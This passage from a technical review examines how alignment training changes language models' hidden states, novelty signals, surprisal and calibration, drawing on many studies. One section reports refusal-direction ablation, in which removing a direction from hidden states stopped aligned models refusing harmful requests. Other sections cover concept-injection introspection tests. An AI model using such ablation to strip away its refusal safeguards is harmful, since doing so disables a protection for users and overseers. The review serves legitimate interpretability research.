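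Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected concepts into two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They considered whether the models report an anomaly because the injection makes the prompt's ordinary text look improbable. This explained some of the detections but not all. The models often detected an anomaly but could not name the concept, and guessed common words instead.

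Experiments with random vectors point the other way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asks three aligned models to locate an injection in a text. When the researchers replaced the concept with a random vector of the same size, accuracy was below chance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that random noise hardly affected the model's answers. Yet a Mahalanobis detector would probably flag a random vector of that size, because such a vector moves the hidden state in directions where ordinary states vary little. The models seem to notice familiar concepts in the wrong place more readily than states that are themselves unusual. If so, an assistant might report a recipe in the middle of a contract but not text unlike anything it has seen.

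Even among familiar concepts, detection is uneven. Gemma3-27B reported "garlic" in every trial and "irony" in none, although its replies in the irony trials sometimes drifted towards irony while denying that anything was there. Both Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B reported fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt did not mention injections and simply asked, "Notice anything unusual?", which is much closer to what a real user would ask.

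In one experiment, Lindsey put an anomaly in the text itself by writing an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation, as if the model had said it. When he asked about it in the next turn, the model usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the concept "bread" into the hidden states before that word, the model was more likely to accept it as intentional. The model's judgement therefore depended on whether the word matched its earlier hidden states. This form of detection needs an earlier state to compare the text with, so it might help an assistant notice words that someone else has written into its turns, but not a strange document in a user's first message.

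## Whether classifier results apply to aligned chat models

Fine-tuning often weakened the novelty signal in the RoBERTa experiments of Uppaal and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues. The same loss may not occur in chat models, because alignment training may change hidden states differently. Differences in how the two kinds of training work suggest this, as do a few direct comparisons of base and aligned models.

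### How the two kinds of training differ

The last column of the table gives the predicted effect of each difference on how much a chat model loses general features, such as those for style and source, compared with a classifier. These predictions come from reasoning, not measurement.

| Difference | Classifier | Chat model | Expected loss in the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model learns to produce | One of a few labels | Whole responses | Less |
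| Data | One narrow dataset | A broad mixture | Less, for distinctions within the mixture |
| Output layer | New and untrained | Kept from pretraining | Less |
| Passes through the data | Five to ten | Often one to three | Unclear |
| Weights that change | All | Usually all, sometimes a low-rank update | Similar, or less if low-rank |
| Style of the output | Irrelevant | Training favours a consistent style | More |

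*Domain Feature Collapse* argued that training a classifier keeps only the information that helps to predict its output. If the same is true of chat models, they should keep far more information about the input than a sentiment classifier does, because they have to predict every token of a response, and the right tokens depend on the language, subject and formality of the request. A sentiment classifier only has to extract one judgement from a film review, and the reviewer's style rarely helps with that.

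An experiment on pretrained models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It ranked the directions in a model's hidden states by how much ordinary text varies along them. Keeping only the top ten directions reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 97.0% to 15.5%, while removing only those ten reduced it to 96.6%. The image classifier described earlier needed only its top nine directions, so the others, where unusual inputs often stand out, could be neglected. A language model seems to need many of these lower-ranked directions for its normal work.

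A broad alignment mixture should help for a similar reason. It may contain code, mathematics and casual conversation, which call for different responses, so features that mark the kind of text stay useful. But this protects only the distinctions that the mixture contains. If garbled contracts almost never appear in the training conversations, for example, the training does little to preserve a feature that marks them.

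In Kumar and colleagues' account of feature distortion, an untrained output layer, or head, changes the model's features as the head is trained. A chat model keeps its pretrained output layer, so it starts fine-tuning with sensible predictions. RLHF does add a new head to the reward model, but the reward model is usually a separate copy of the network, so any distortion there doesn't change the assistant's own weights.

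The number of passes over the training data is a poor predictor of how much damage fine-tuning does. Ten passes over 10,000 newsgroup posts and one pass over 100,000 conversations both involve 100,000 training examples. In Uppaal and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage on newsgroup posts also came in the first pass.

Low-rank training limits what fine-tuning can change. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $A$ has only a few rows. If $A$ has 16 rows and the hidden states have 4,096 numbers, there are at least 4,080 independent directions $x$ for which $Ax = 0$. The new matrix gives the same output as the old one along these directions. Liu and colleagues used LoRA in their LLaMA experiments, in which far OOD detection survived fine-tuning. But developers of large chat models usually update all the weights, as the RoBERTa researchers did, so detection may survive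 less well in chat models than the LLaMA experiments suggest.

Preference training could weaken the signal further by favouring one style of answer. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts and drew 16 summaries of each post. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after SFT alone, and summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. If a model answers every input in the same style, representing the input's style is less useful for producing the answer.

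Most of these differences suggest that chat models lose less of the signal than classifiers do, but reasoning alone cannot establish how much less. This reasoning relies on the assumption that training discards whatever the objective does not need, which may not be true of ordinary training.

### How alignment changes the shape of the hidden states

Li and colleagues also followed one model through post-training. They used Tülu 3.1, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the effective rank of its hidden states at the last token. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along direction $i$, the effective rank is

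$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

If two directions each hold half the variance, the effective rank is 2. If one holds 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

The effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rise is evidence against the simplest version of the erasure argument, in which fine-tuning compresses the hidden states into the few directions the task needs. The later fall fits that version better, so the effect may depend on the stage of training.

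A higher effective rank could make unusual inputs easier or harder to detect. It could give them more ways to differ from ordinary inputs, but it could also mean that ordinary inputs vary in more directions, leaving fewer in which an unusual input stands out. Li and colleagues did not run a detector, so their results cannot show which effect is larger.

### Truthfulness and refusal before and after alignment

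Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared specific directions in the hidden states of base and aligned models. Their main experiments used the Llama 3.1 8B base model and two models built separately from it, the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 SFT model and Meta's Instruct model. The comparison therefore does not follow one model through successive stages.

The researchers found a direction for truthfulness by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They used this direction as a probe, fitting it on five collections of statements and testing it on a sixth. The table gives the average accuracy over the six choices of test collection.

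| Model tested | Probe from the same model | Probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 89.5% | – |
| Tülu SFT | 90.6% | 91.3% |
| Meta Instruct | 92.7% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe worked at least as well on the aligned models as their own probes did. The base and aligned models' directions were also very similar. Adding the base model's direction to an aligned model's hidden states changed the model's "true" or "false" answers almost exactly as much as adding the aligned model's own direction did. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

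Refusal changed more. Du and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for 128 harmless requests from the average for 128 harmful ones. They then either removed the resulting direction from the aligned model, which should stop it refusing harmful requests, or added it, which should make it refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of requests each aligned model refused.

| Model and test | Unchanged | Own direction | Base model's direction |
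|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful, removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmful, removed | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, harmful, removed | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless, added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, harmless, added | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, harmless, added | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had little effect. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, but removing the base direction from Qwen stopped most of its refusals, and adding the base direction to the Tülu SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. In Llama, the low similarity between the base and Instruct directions may come partly from the method, because the researchers chose the most effective token position for each model, which was the fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model and the last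 in the Instruct model.

A model needs to represent what kind of text it is reading to predict the next word, so pretraining should encourage such features. In this respect they resemble truthfulness more than refusal, which developers train deliberately. By analogy, a general novelty signal should survive alignment better than its connection to the model's answer. This supports the view that the signal survives, but the analogy is loose. A truthfulness probe needs only one direction that separates two labelled groups of short statements, whereas a Mahalanobis detector has no labelled examples of unusual inputs and depends on how ordinary inputs vary in every direction.

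Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between base and aligned models as they judged statements. States from the base model nearly always worked in the aligned model, but states from the aligned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. A detector fitted to the base model could mistake these additions for signs of an unusual input, so anyone comparing detectors before and after alignment should refit the detector to each model's own hidden states.

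### OOD detectors that look for wrong answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two OOD detectors from image classification to language models. They treated each next-token prediction as a choice among classes, with one class for every token in the vocabulary. One detector measures how closely the final hidden state lines up with the output layer's vector for the most likely token. The other measures how far the state would have to move for a different token to win. For Llama, whose output layer has no bias terms, the second distance is

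$$D(z,c) = \frac{(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top z}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c \rVert},$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $\hat c$ is the most likely token, $c$ is an alternative and $w_c$ is the output layer's vector for $c$. The detector divides $D$ by the length of $z$, then averages over the alternatives and over the tokens of the response. A low score means that small changes in the hidden state could have changed the response.

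In two aligned models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, this second detector separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.77 on three sets of reasoning questions. The researchers also tested the Llama base model on one of these sets, which has 1,221 commonsense questions.

| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.591 | 0.632 |
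| Largest token probability | 0.555 | 0.660 |
| Alignment with the top token's vector | 0.627 | 0.661 |
| Distance to other tokens | 0.627 | 0.682 |

All four scores are higher for the aligned model, so post-training does not seem to have removed the information they use. But the comparison is not controlled, because each model answered the questions itself and the two may have made different kinds of mistakes. With this many questions, chance could also explain the smaller differences.

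The detectors predict whether an answer is wrong, not whether the input is unusual. A model can make an arithmetic mistake on an ordinary question or answer a strange one correctly. The alignment-based detector also worked without a reference set. It needs an estimate of the average hidden state in training, and for Llama the researchers used the zero vector. Replacing it with the average over training questions from the same dataset lowered the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.628. These scores therefore seem to measure uncertainty about the next token more than distance from familiar text.

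### Coping with an unfamiliar input and noticing it

Researchers often use "out-of-distribution" both for tests of whether a model responds well to unfamiliar inputs and for tests of whether its activations or probabilities distinguish those inputs from ordinary ones. This makes it easy to mistake evidence of one ability for evidence of the other.

Kirk and colleagues measured how well models handle unfamiliar inputs. They tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles, and models trained to follow instructions on two new sets of instructions, the harder of which asked for several steps in one request. They used GPT-4 to compare each response with a reference answer. RLHF models did better than SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar inputs was about the same for both on news articles and the easier instructions,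 and was clearly smaller for RLHF models only on the multi-step requests.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning can restore some of the accuracy on unfamiliar problems that a model loses during SFT, although it helps less after a long SFT run.

None of this shows whether the models' hidden states distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A summariser might handle a news article well because its hidden states encode the main points but not whether the text came from Reddit or a newspaper. That would make it more reliable on news but make news harder to detect as unusual. The opposite can also happen. In the simplified network from Kumar and colleagues, fine-tuning made the answer to an unusual input worse but made the input easier to detect.

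### The missing comparison, and the closest substitutes

The most direct test would be to run one OOD detector on the hidden states of a single model's base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. No known study does this, although developers have released suitable checkpoints for several models. The available studies that compare training stages measure something else.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the same kind of probe to four stages of OLMo-2-7B, but the probe reads information that the model must track within a prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 78.7% in the base model to 95.3% after SFT, then levelled off. SFT can therefore make some information easier to read from hidden states, though the study does not establish when the underlying representation formed.

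*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can detect that something is wrong, but it disturbs the activations and leaves the text unchanged. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B answered at chance when asked about the disturbance. After SFT, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew. DPO made it more likely to say "no" but no less sensitive. But models from the same family became accurate at detecting injected concepts only after DPO, so the training stage that matters may depend on the kind of disturbance.

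The closest test of familiarity with text uses token probabilities. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, asked how well one can tell whether OLMo 2 1B has trained on a particular document. They matched documents of their own in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the base model's training, replacing about 0.2% of the data with the chosen documents. The Allen Institute's original run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements, served as a control.

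The researchers then put both models through the same post-training. At each stage, they scored each document by how much more probable it was under the altered model than under the control. The table covers 4,832 pairs of documents, where the model was trained once on one document and never on the other. The gain is the average difference in score between the two documents in a pair.

| Stage | Gain in log probability per token | Gain in standard deviations | AUROC |
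|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 0.0221 | 0.71 | 0.767 |
| After SFT | 0.0155 | 0.65 | 0.731 |
| After DPO | 0.0199 | 0.58 | 0.708 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.55 | 0.697 |

Before post-training, seeing a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable on average. After post-training, 89% of this gain remained, but the AUROC's advantage over guessing fell by about a quarter. Between SFT and DPO, the average gain rose, but the AUROC fell because the gain varied more from pair to pair. A signal can therefore become less useful for judging a single text even when its average strength changes little.

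The loss also varied by type of text. The AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but rose from 0.718 to 0.737 for scientific papers.

This is good evidence that post-training can partly erode a novelty signal, at least in a small model. But the seen and unseen documents come from the same sources, so the distinction is much finer than the one between a flight request and a recipe. Detecting it also depends on having a control model, since scores that used only the altered model stayed within 0.07 of chance when Banaei and colleagues pooled all the sources. Differences between kinds of text can be much easier to detect. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detecting post-training data, found that one kind of membership score separated mathematics problems from general questions with an AUROC of 0.95, even though the model had trained on neither set.

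Even with hidden states from every stage, a single detector could give a misleading answer. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised how a text's hidden states change from layer to layer in Qwen3-0.6B. One score based on these changes separated spam from normal text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 when the two groups had similar lengths. When ironic tweets were the unusual inputs, a classifier trained on labelled examples scored 0.614, while a distance from the non-ironic tweets scored 0.435, worse than guessing.

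The distance failed because the ironic tweets formed a tighter group. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre from that mean plus its total variance. Suppose ordinary texts are centred on the reference mean and have a variance of 1 in each of two directions. Their average squared distance is $0 + 2 = 2$. If unusual texts have a centre one unit away but a variance of only 0.25 in each direction, their average is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, so they lie closer to the reference mean on average even though their centre is further away.

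Alignment could change how spread out the hidden states are for either ordinary or unusual inputs, so a fall in a distance-based AUROC would not by itself show that the two groups could no longer be told apart from the hidden states. A comparison across training stages would need texts of similar length, and a probe trained on labelled examples as well as the distance measure.

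## What alignment training does to token probabilities and confidence

Banaei and colleagues found that post-training made token probabilities a less reliable guide to whether a model had seen a document. Perplexity detectors rely on the broader assumption that a model assigns low probability to rare text. A text's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in nats (natural logarithm) or bits (base 2). Pretraining links surprisal to rarity because a model lowers its loss by matching how often each continuation occurs in its training text. Alignment training has other objectives, so it may weaken this link.

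The surprise of a prompt $x$ is $-\log p(x)$, while the model's confidence in a response $y$ depends on $p(y \mid x)$. These can vary independently. An unusual prompt can have a certain answer, as when "What is the capital of France?" is typed backwards, and an ordinary question such as "Will my flight to Oslo leave on time on Friday?" can have an uncertain one. Most research on alignment and probabilities concerns uncertainty about answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether a model registers unusual inputs.

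### How rewards change surprise

In RLHF, developers usually reward good responses but penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, normally its version after SFT. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the reference model's probability for a response to a given prompt, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

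$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Putting that into the objective turns it into

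$$\beta\log Z \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The sum is another KL divergence, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best new probability is therefore proportional to the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and DPO has the same optimum.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one friendly and one curt, and $\beta = 0.5$.

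| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × $e^{r/\beta}$ | New probability | Surprise before and after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.6 | 1 | 4.43 | 0.917 | 0.51 and 0.09 |
| Curt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.083 | 0.92 and 2.49 |

The curt response now has a much higher surprisal under the model, although people write it just as often as before. Rewards can also make a rare phrase look common. If a stock phrase has a reference probability of 0.01 and a reward of 2, and everything else has a reward of 0, its probability rises to 0.36 and its surprisal falls from 4.61 nats to 1.03.

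In general, the new surprise is

$$-\log\pi^*(y) = -\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log Z,$$

so it mixes rarity with reward. A detector that reads only the left-hand side cannot tell whether a response scores badly because it is rare or because raters disliked it. Comparing the aligned model with its reference, as the likelihood-ratio detector does, would cancel the rarity and leave the reward. Real training may stop short of this optimum, but it pushes in this direction.

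### No loss on user text

The derivation covers responses, whereas an unusual input usually arrives in the user's message. In SFT, developers usually compute the loss on the response alone:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If a training conversation opens with "need 2 get 2 oslo fri, cheapest u got", the message is context and the loss covers only the tokens of the reply, so predicting the message's spelling does not reduce the loss. The reward objective and the DPO loss also depend only on $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the reply given the message, and the KL penalty compares the trained and reference models on their responses. Unless a developer mixes ordinary text back into training, nothing directly preserves the model's probabilities for what users write.

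The probabilities a model assigns to user text don't necessarily collapse during alignment training, because the same weights predict both user text and responses, and the model still has to understand a message to answer it. But any change in those probabilities is a by-product of learning to reply, and the training objective doesn't correct it.

### Predicting text written by people

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with RLHF versions on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, recent news stories and conversations with assistants. The RLHF models had higher perplexity on all nine, even the assistant conversations.

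Part of the loss could come from the format, since chat models are trained on user and assistant turns, and a bare news story is unusual input for them. To test whether the loss was superficial, the researchers trained both kinds of model further on each collection. This should have removed any disadvantage from the format, but the base models generally still performed better.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect depends on who wrote the text. When an RLHF model continued its own writing, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On text by people, the RLHF models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that aligned models also write less like people. Given the same opening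 by a human author, they reused fewer word sequences from a large collection of human text than base models did, in every domain tested. A text may therefore have high perplexity under an aligned model partly because it differs from how an assistant would write.

Higher perplexity harms a detector only if the increase is uneven across texts. If every text became more surprising by the same amount, the ranking of texts and the AUROC would stay the same, and a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs would simply move up. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) gives figures from which we can estimate the unevenness. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, instruction tuning raised perplexity from 76.4 to 153.5 on one collection of ordinary English and from 45.2 to 63.7 on another, which is an extra 1.0 and 0.5 bits of surprise per word,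 respectively. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both increases were about 0.5 bits, so the unevenness varies from model to model.

### Surprise and human reading times

Kuribayashi and colleagues collected those figures for a different purpose. People read unexpected words more slowly, so reading times offer a measure of surprise that is independent of language models. Surprisal theory holds that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026, *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*). If alignment distorts surprise, an aligned model should predict reading times less well.

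Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted one statistical model of reading times using word length and frequency, then a second that also used a language model's surprisal. The improvement in fit shows how much the surprisal contributes. The table gives their results for the Dundee Corpus, which records readers' eye movements, and higher values mean a better fit.

| Model | Perplexity, base | Perplexity, tuned | Fit, base | Fit, tuned |
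|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.4 | 153.5 | 10.33 | 8.97 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 | 123.4 | 9.44 | 9.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.3 | 112.1 | 8.21 | 8.67 |
| Falcon 7B | 97.9 | 131.5 | 9.08 | 11.18 |
| Falcon 40B | 77.7 | 92.5 | 8.53 | 9.06 |

Tuning improved the fit between surprisal and reading times in eight of 14 comparisons, which covered these models, two versions of GPT-3.5 and a second collection of reading times. The fit always improved for Falcon, which had only supervised tuning, and always worsened for GPT-3.5.

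Among base models, those with higher perplexity predict reading times better. Tuning raised perplexity in most cases, so the tuned models should have predicted them considerably better. Instead, they predicted reading times less well than base models of equal perplexity in 32 of 34 comparisons, which also included measures of the model's uncertainty before each word. Much of the surprise that tuning adds evidently does not match readers' surprise. Telling the tuned models to predict the next word did not change the pattern.

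*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports similar, more recent evidence. The study assembled transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. In one task, people judged whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words. The researchers measured how much probability Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 models gave to each person's response. Post-trained models gave these responses less probability than their base models did in almost every comparison, and the gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. The gap also grew across Qwen's generations, from an average effect size of 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

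Greater confidence does not fully explain why the post-trained models predicted people less well. They also picked people's responses less often, which would not have happened if post-training had only concentrated probability on the same top choice. Further training does not always cause this loss. Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on some of these experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. But these experiments mostly measure people's choices, not how strange they find a text.

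Reading times are also an imperfect measure of rarity, so a model could track rarity closely and still predict reading times poorly. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) describes earlier findings that larger models fit reading times worse because they predict rare words too well, an effect unrelated to alignment. Readers can also struggle for reasons other than rarity. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", the word "was" forces them to reinterpret the sentence. Timkey and colleagues report that GPT-2's surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds at this point, while the real delay is over 300 milliseconds.

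Surprisal from intermediate layers may match human reading times better than surprisal from the final layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used the logit lens to read surprisal from intermediate layers. In one set of reading times, the average fit was 23.8 for layers between 20% and 40% of the way through the network and 7.1 for the last fifth. On a slower task, in which people chose between two continuations, the last layers did best. All the models were base models, so it remains open whether alignment changes surprisal in the earlier layers.

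### Confidence in answers before and after alignment

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers usually sort answers into $M$ bands of confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers and $|B_m|$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the size, accuracy and average confidence of band $m$. A model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right has an error of 0.20.

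The best-known early evidence came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report for the finding that base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. Later work has found the same pattern.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to open-ended questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

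Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model gives its preferred answers a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, its average loss is $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$. Lowering its confidence to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673, so training tends to correct the error, provided the model can predict how its answers are likely to be distributed. Rewarding correct answers does not have this effect, because a model that is right 60% of the time gets the most reward by always giving its preferred answer, which makes it 100% confident but no more accurate.

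In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, as this account predicts. Miscalibration also has other causes. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics before answering, because they could not predict their final answer in advance.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the effect of tuning from that of the chat template, the fixed format that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives the calibration error on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

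| Model | Base | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Tuning accounts for most of the increase. The template adds a little because models assign higher confidence to an answer in their own turn than to the same answer in the user's turn.

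### Confident answers about unfamiliar names

Doubt about an answer and unfamiliarity with an input overlap when a question is about an obscure person or place. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked base and aligned models 22,267 factual questions and counted the answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. They also tracked Tülu 3 through each stage of training. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens of the answer.

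| Stage | First-token entropy (nats) | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became nearly 14 times as common. Much of that increase reflects a fourfold rise in confident answers of all kinds. The share of confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, which is still a serious problem for anyone who skips checking when the model is confident. The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B.

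The rise during SFT seems to conflict with the Mistral result, in which SFT did little damage. One possible reason is that the pretraining argument applies only to questions like those in the training data. If almost every answer in an SFT dataset is right, imitating those answers teaches the model to be confident.

Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Base models usually gave low probabilities to their answers about such subjects, so their confidence served as a rough novelty signal, which post-training weakened. A post-trained model may still detect unfamiliar names, since Ferrando and colleagues found features for unknown names active in an aligned Gemma 2.

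Huang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for an internal warning of wrong answers in Mistral 7B and did not find one. The gap between the two most likely tokens stayed near zero until about 85% of the way through the network, then widened as sharply for wrong answers as for right ones. But this gap measures how strongly the model favors one answer, and a probe for familiarity with the name might still have separated wrong answers from right ones.

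Researchers have not identified which part of the network causes the extra confidence. One candidate was "entropy neurons", which raise or lower a model's confidence without favouring particular tokens. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in base and aligned models, so they do not seem to explain the extra confidence.

### How often leading models guess

Aligned models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares language models, built a test called AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The test penalises wrong answers because ordinary grading rewards guessing. When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

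The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong guesses among all the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrong on 20 and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. The three lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' list are 1%, 12% and 13%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

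Developers can change the rate of guessing from one model to the next, so a high rate is not a fixed result of alignment. GPT-6 Astra's 51% was down from 92%, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

In signal detection terms, the rate depends on a model's criterion for answering as well as its sensitivity to its own ignorance, so a low rate does not show that the model knows what it doesn't know. A model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a small model, scored 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. The rate also has no base-model comparison. It concerns doubt about facts, so a model that rarely guesses might still process a garbled contract without comment.

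### Correcting confidence without retraining

Defenders of aligned models can reply that miscalibration is often easy to fix. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax. If two options score 2 and 0, setting $T = 2$ halves the scores and lowers the top probability from 0.88 to 0.73. A developer chooses $T$ using questions with known answers, without changing the model's weights.

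Changing the prompt can also reduce calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely the answer was to be correct. This lowered the error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average across the six models, depending on how they asked. *DiCal* (2026) describes earlier work that recalibrates post-trained models using their hidden states. If such methods succeed, the hidden states must hold information about likely errors that the output probabilities don't accurately reflect.

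These remedies support the view that alignment often distorts the output more than the underlying signal. But better calibration doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 85 are right. Lowering the confidence to 85% makes the model perfectly calibrated on these answers, but the 15 wrong ones still have the same confidence as the rest. When each question has two answer options, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, so it cannot improve the AUROC for detecting errors.

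Studies disagree on how well an aligned model's confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues used the spread of meanings among repeated answers to tell them apart, and report an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for aligned ones. They also tried five remedies that leave the weights unchanged, but none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of correct answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports better results for Qwen3-4B, whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.809 after further reinforcement learning and 0.785 after DPO. Further supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in that model, but unlike the five remedies, it changes the weights.

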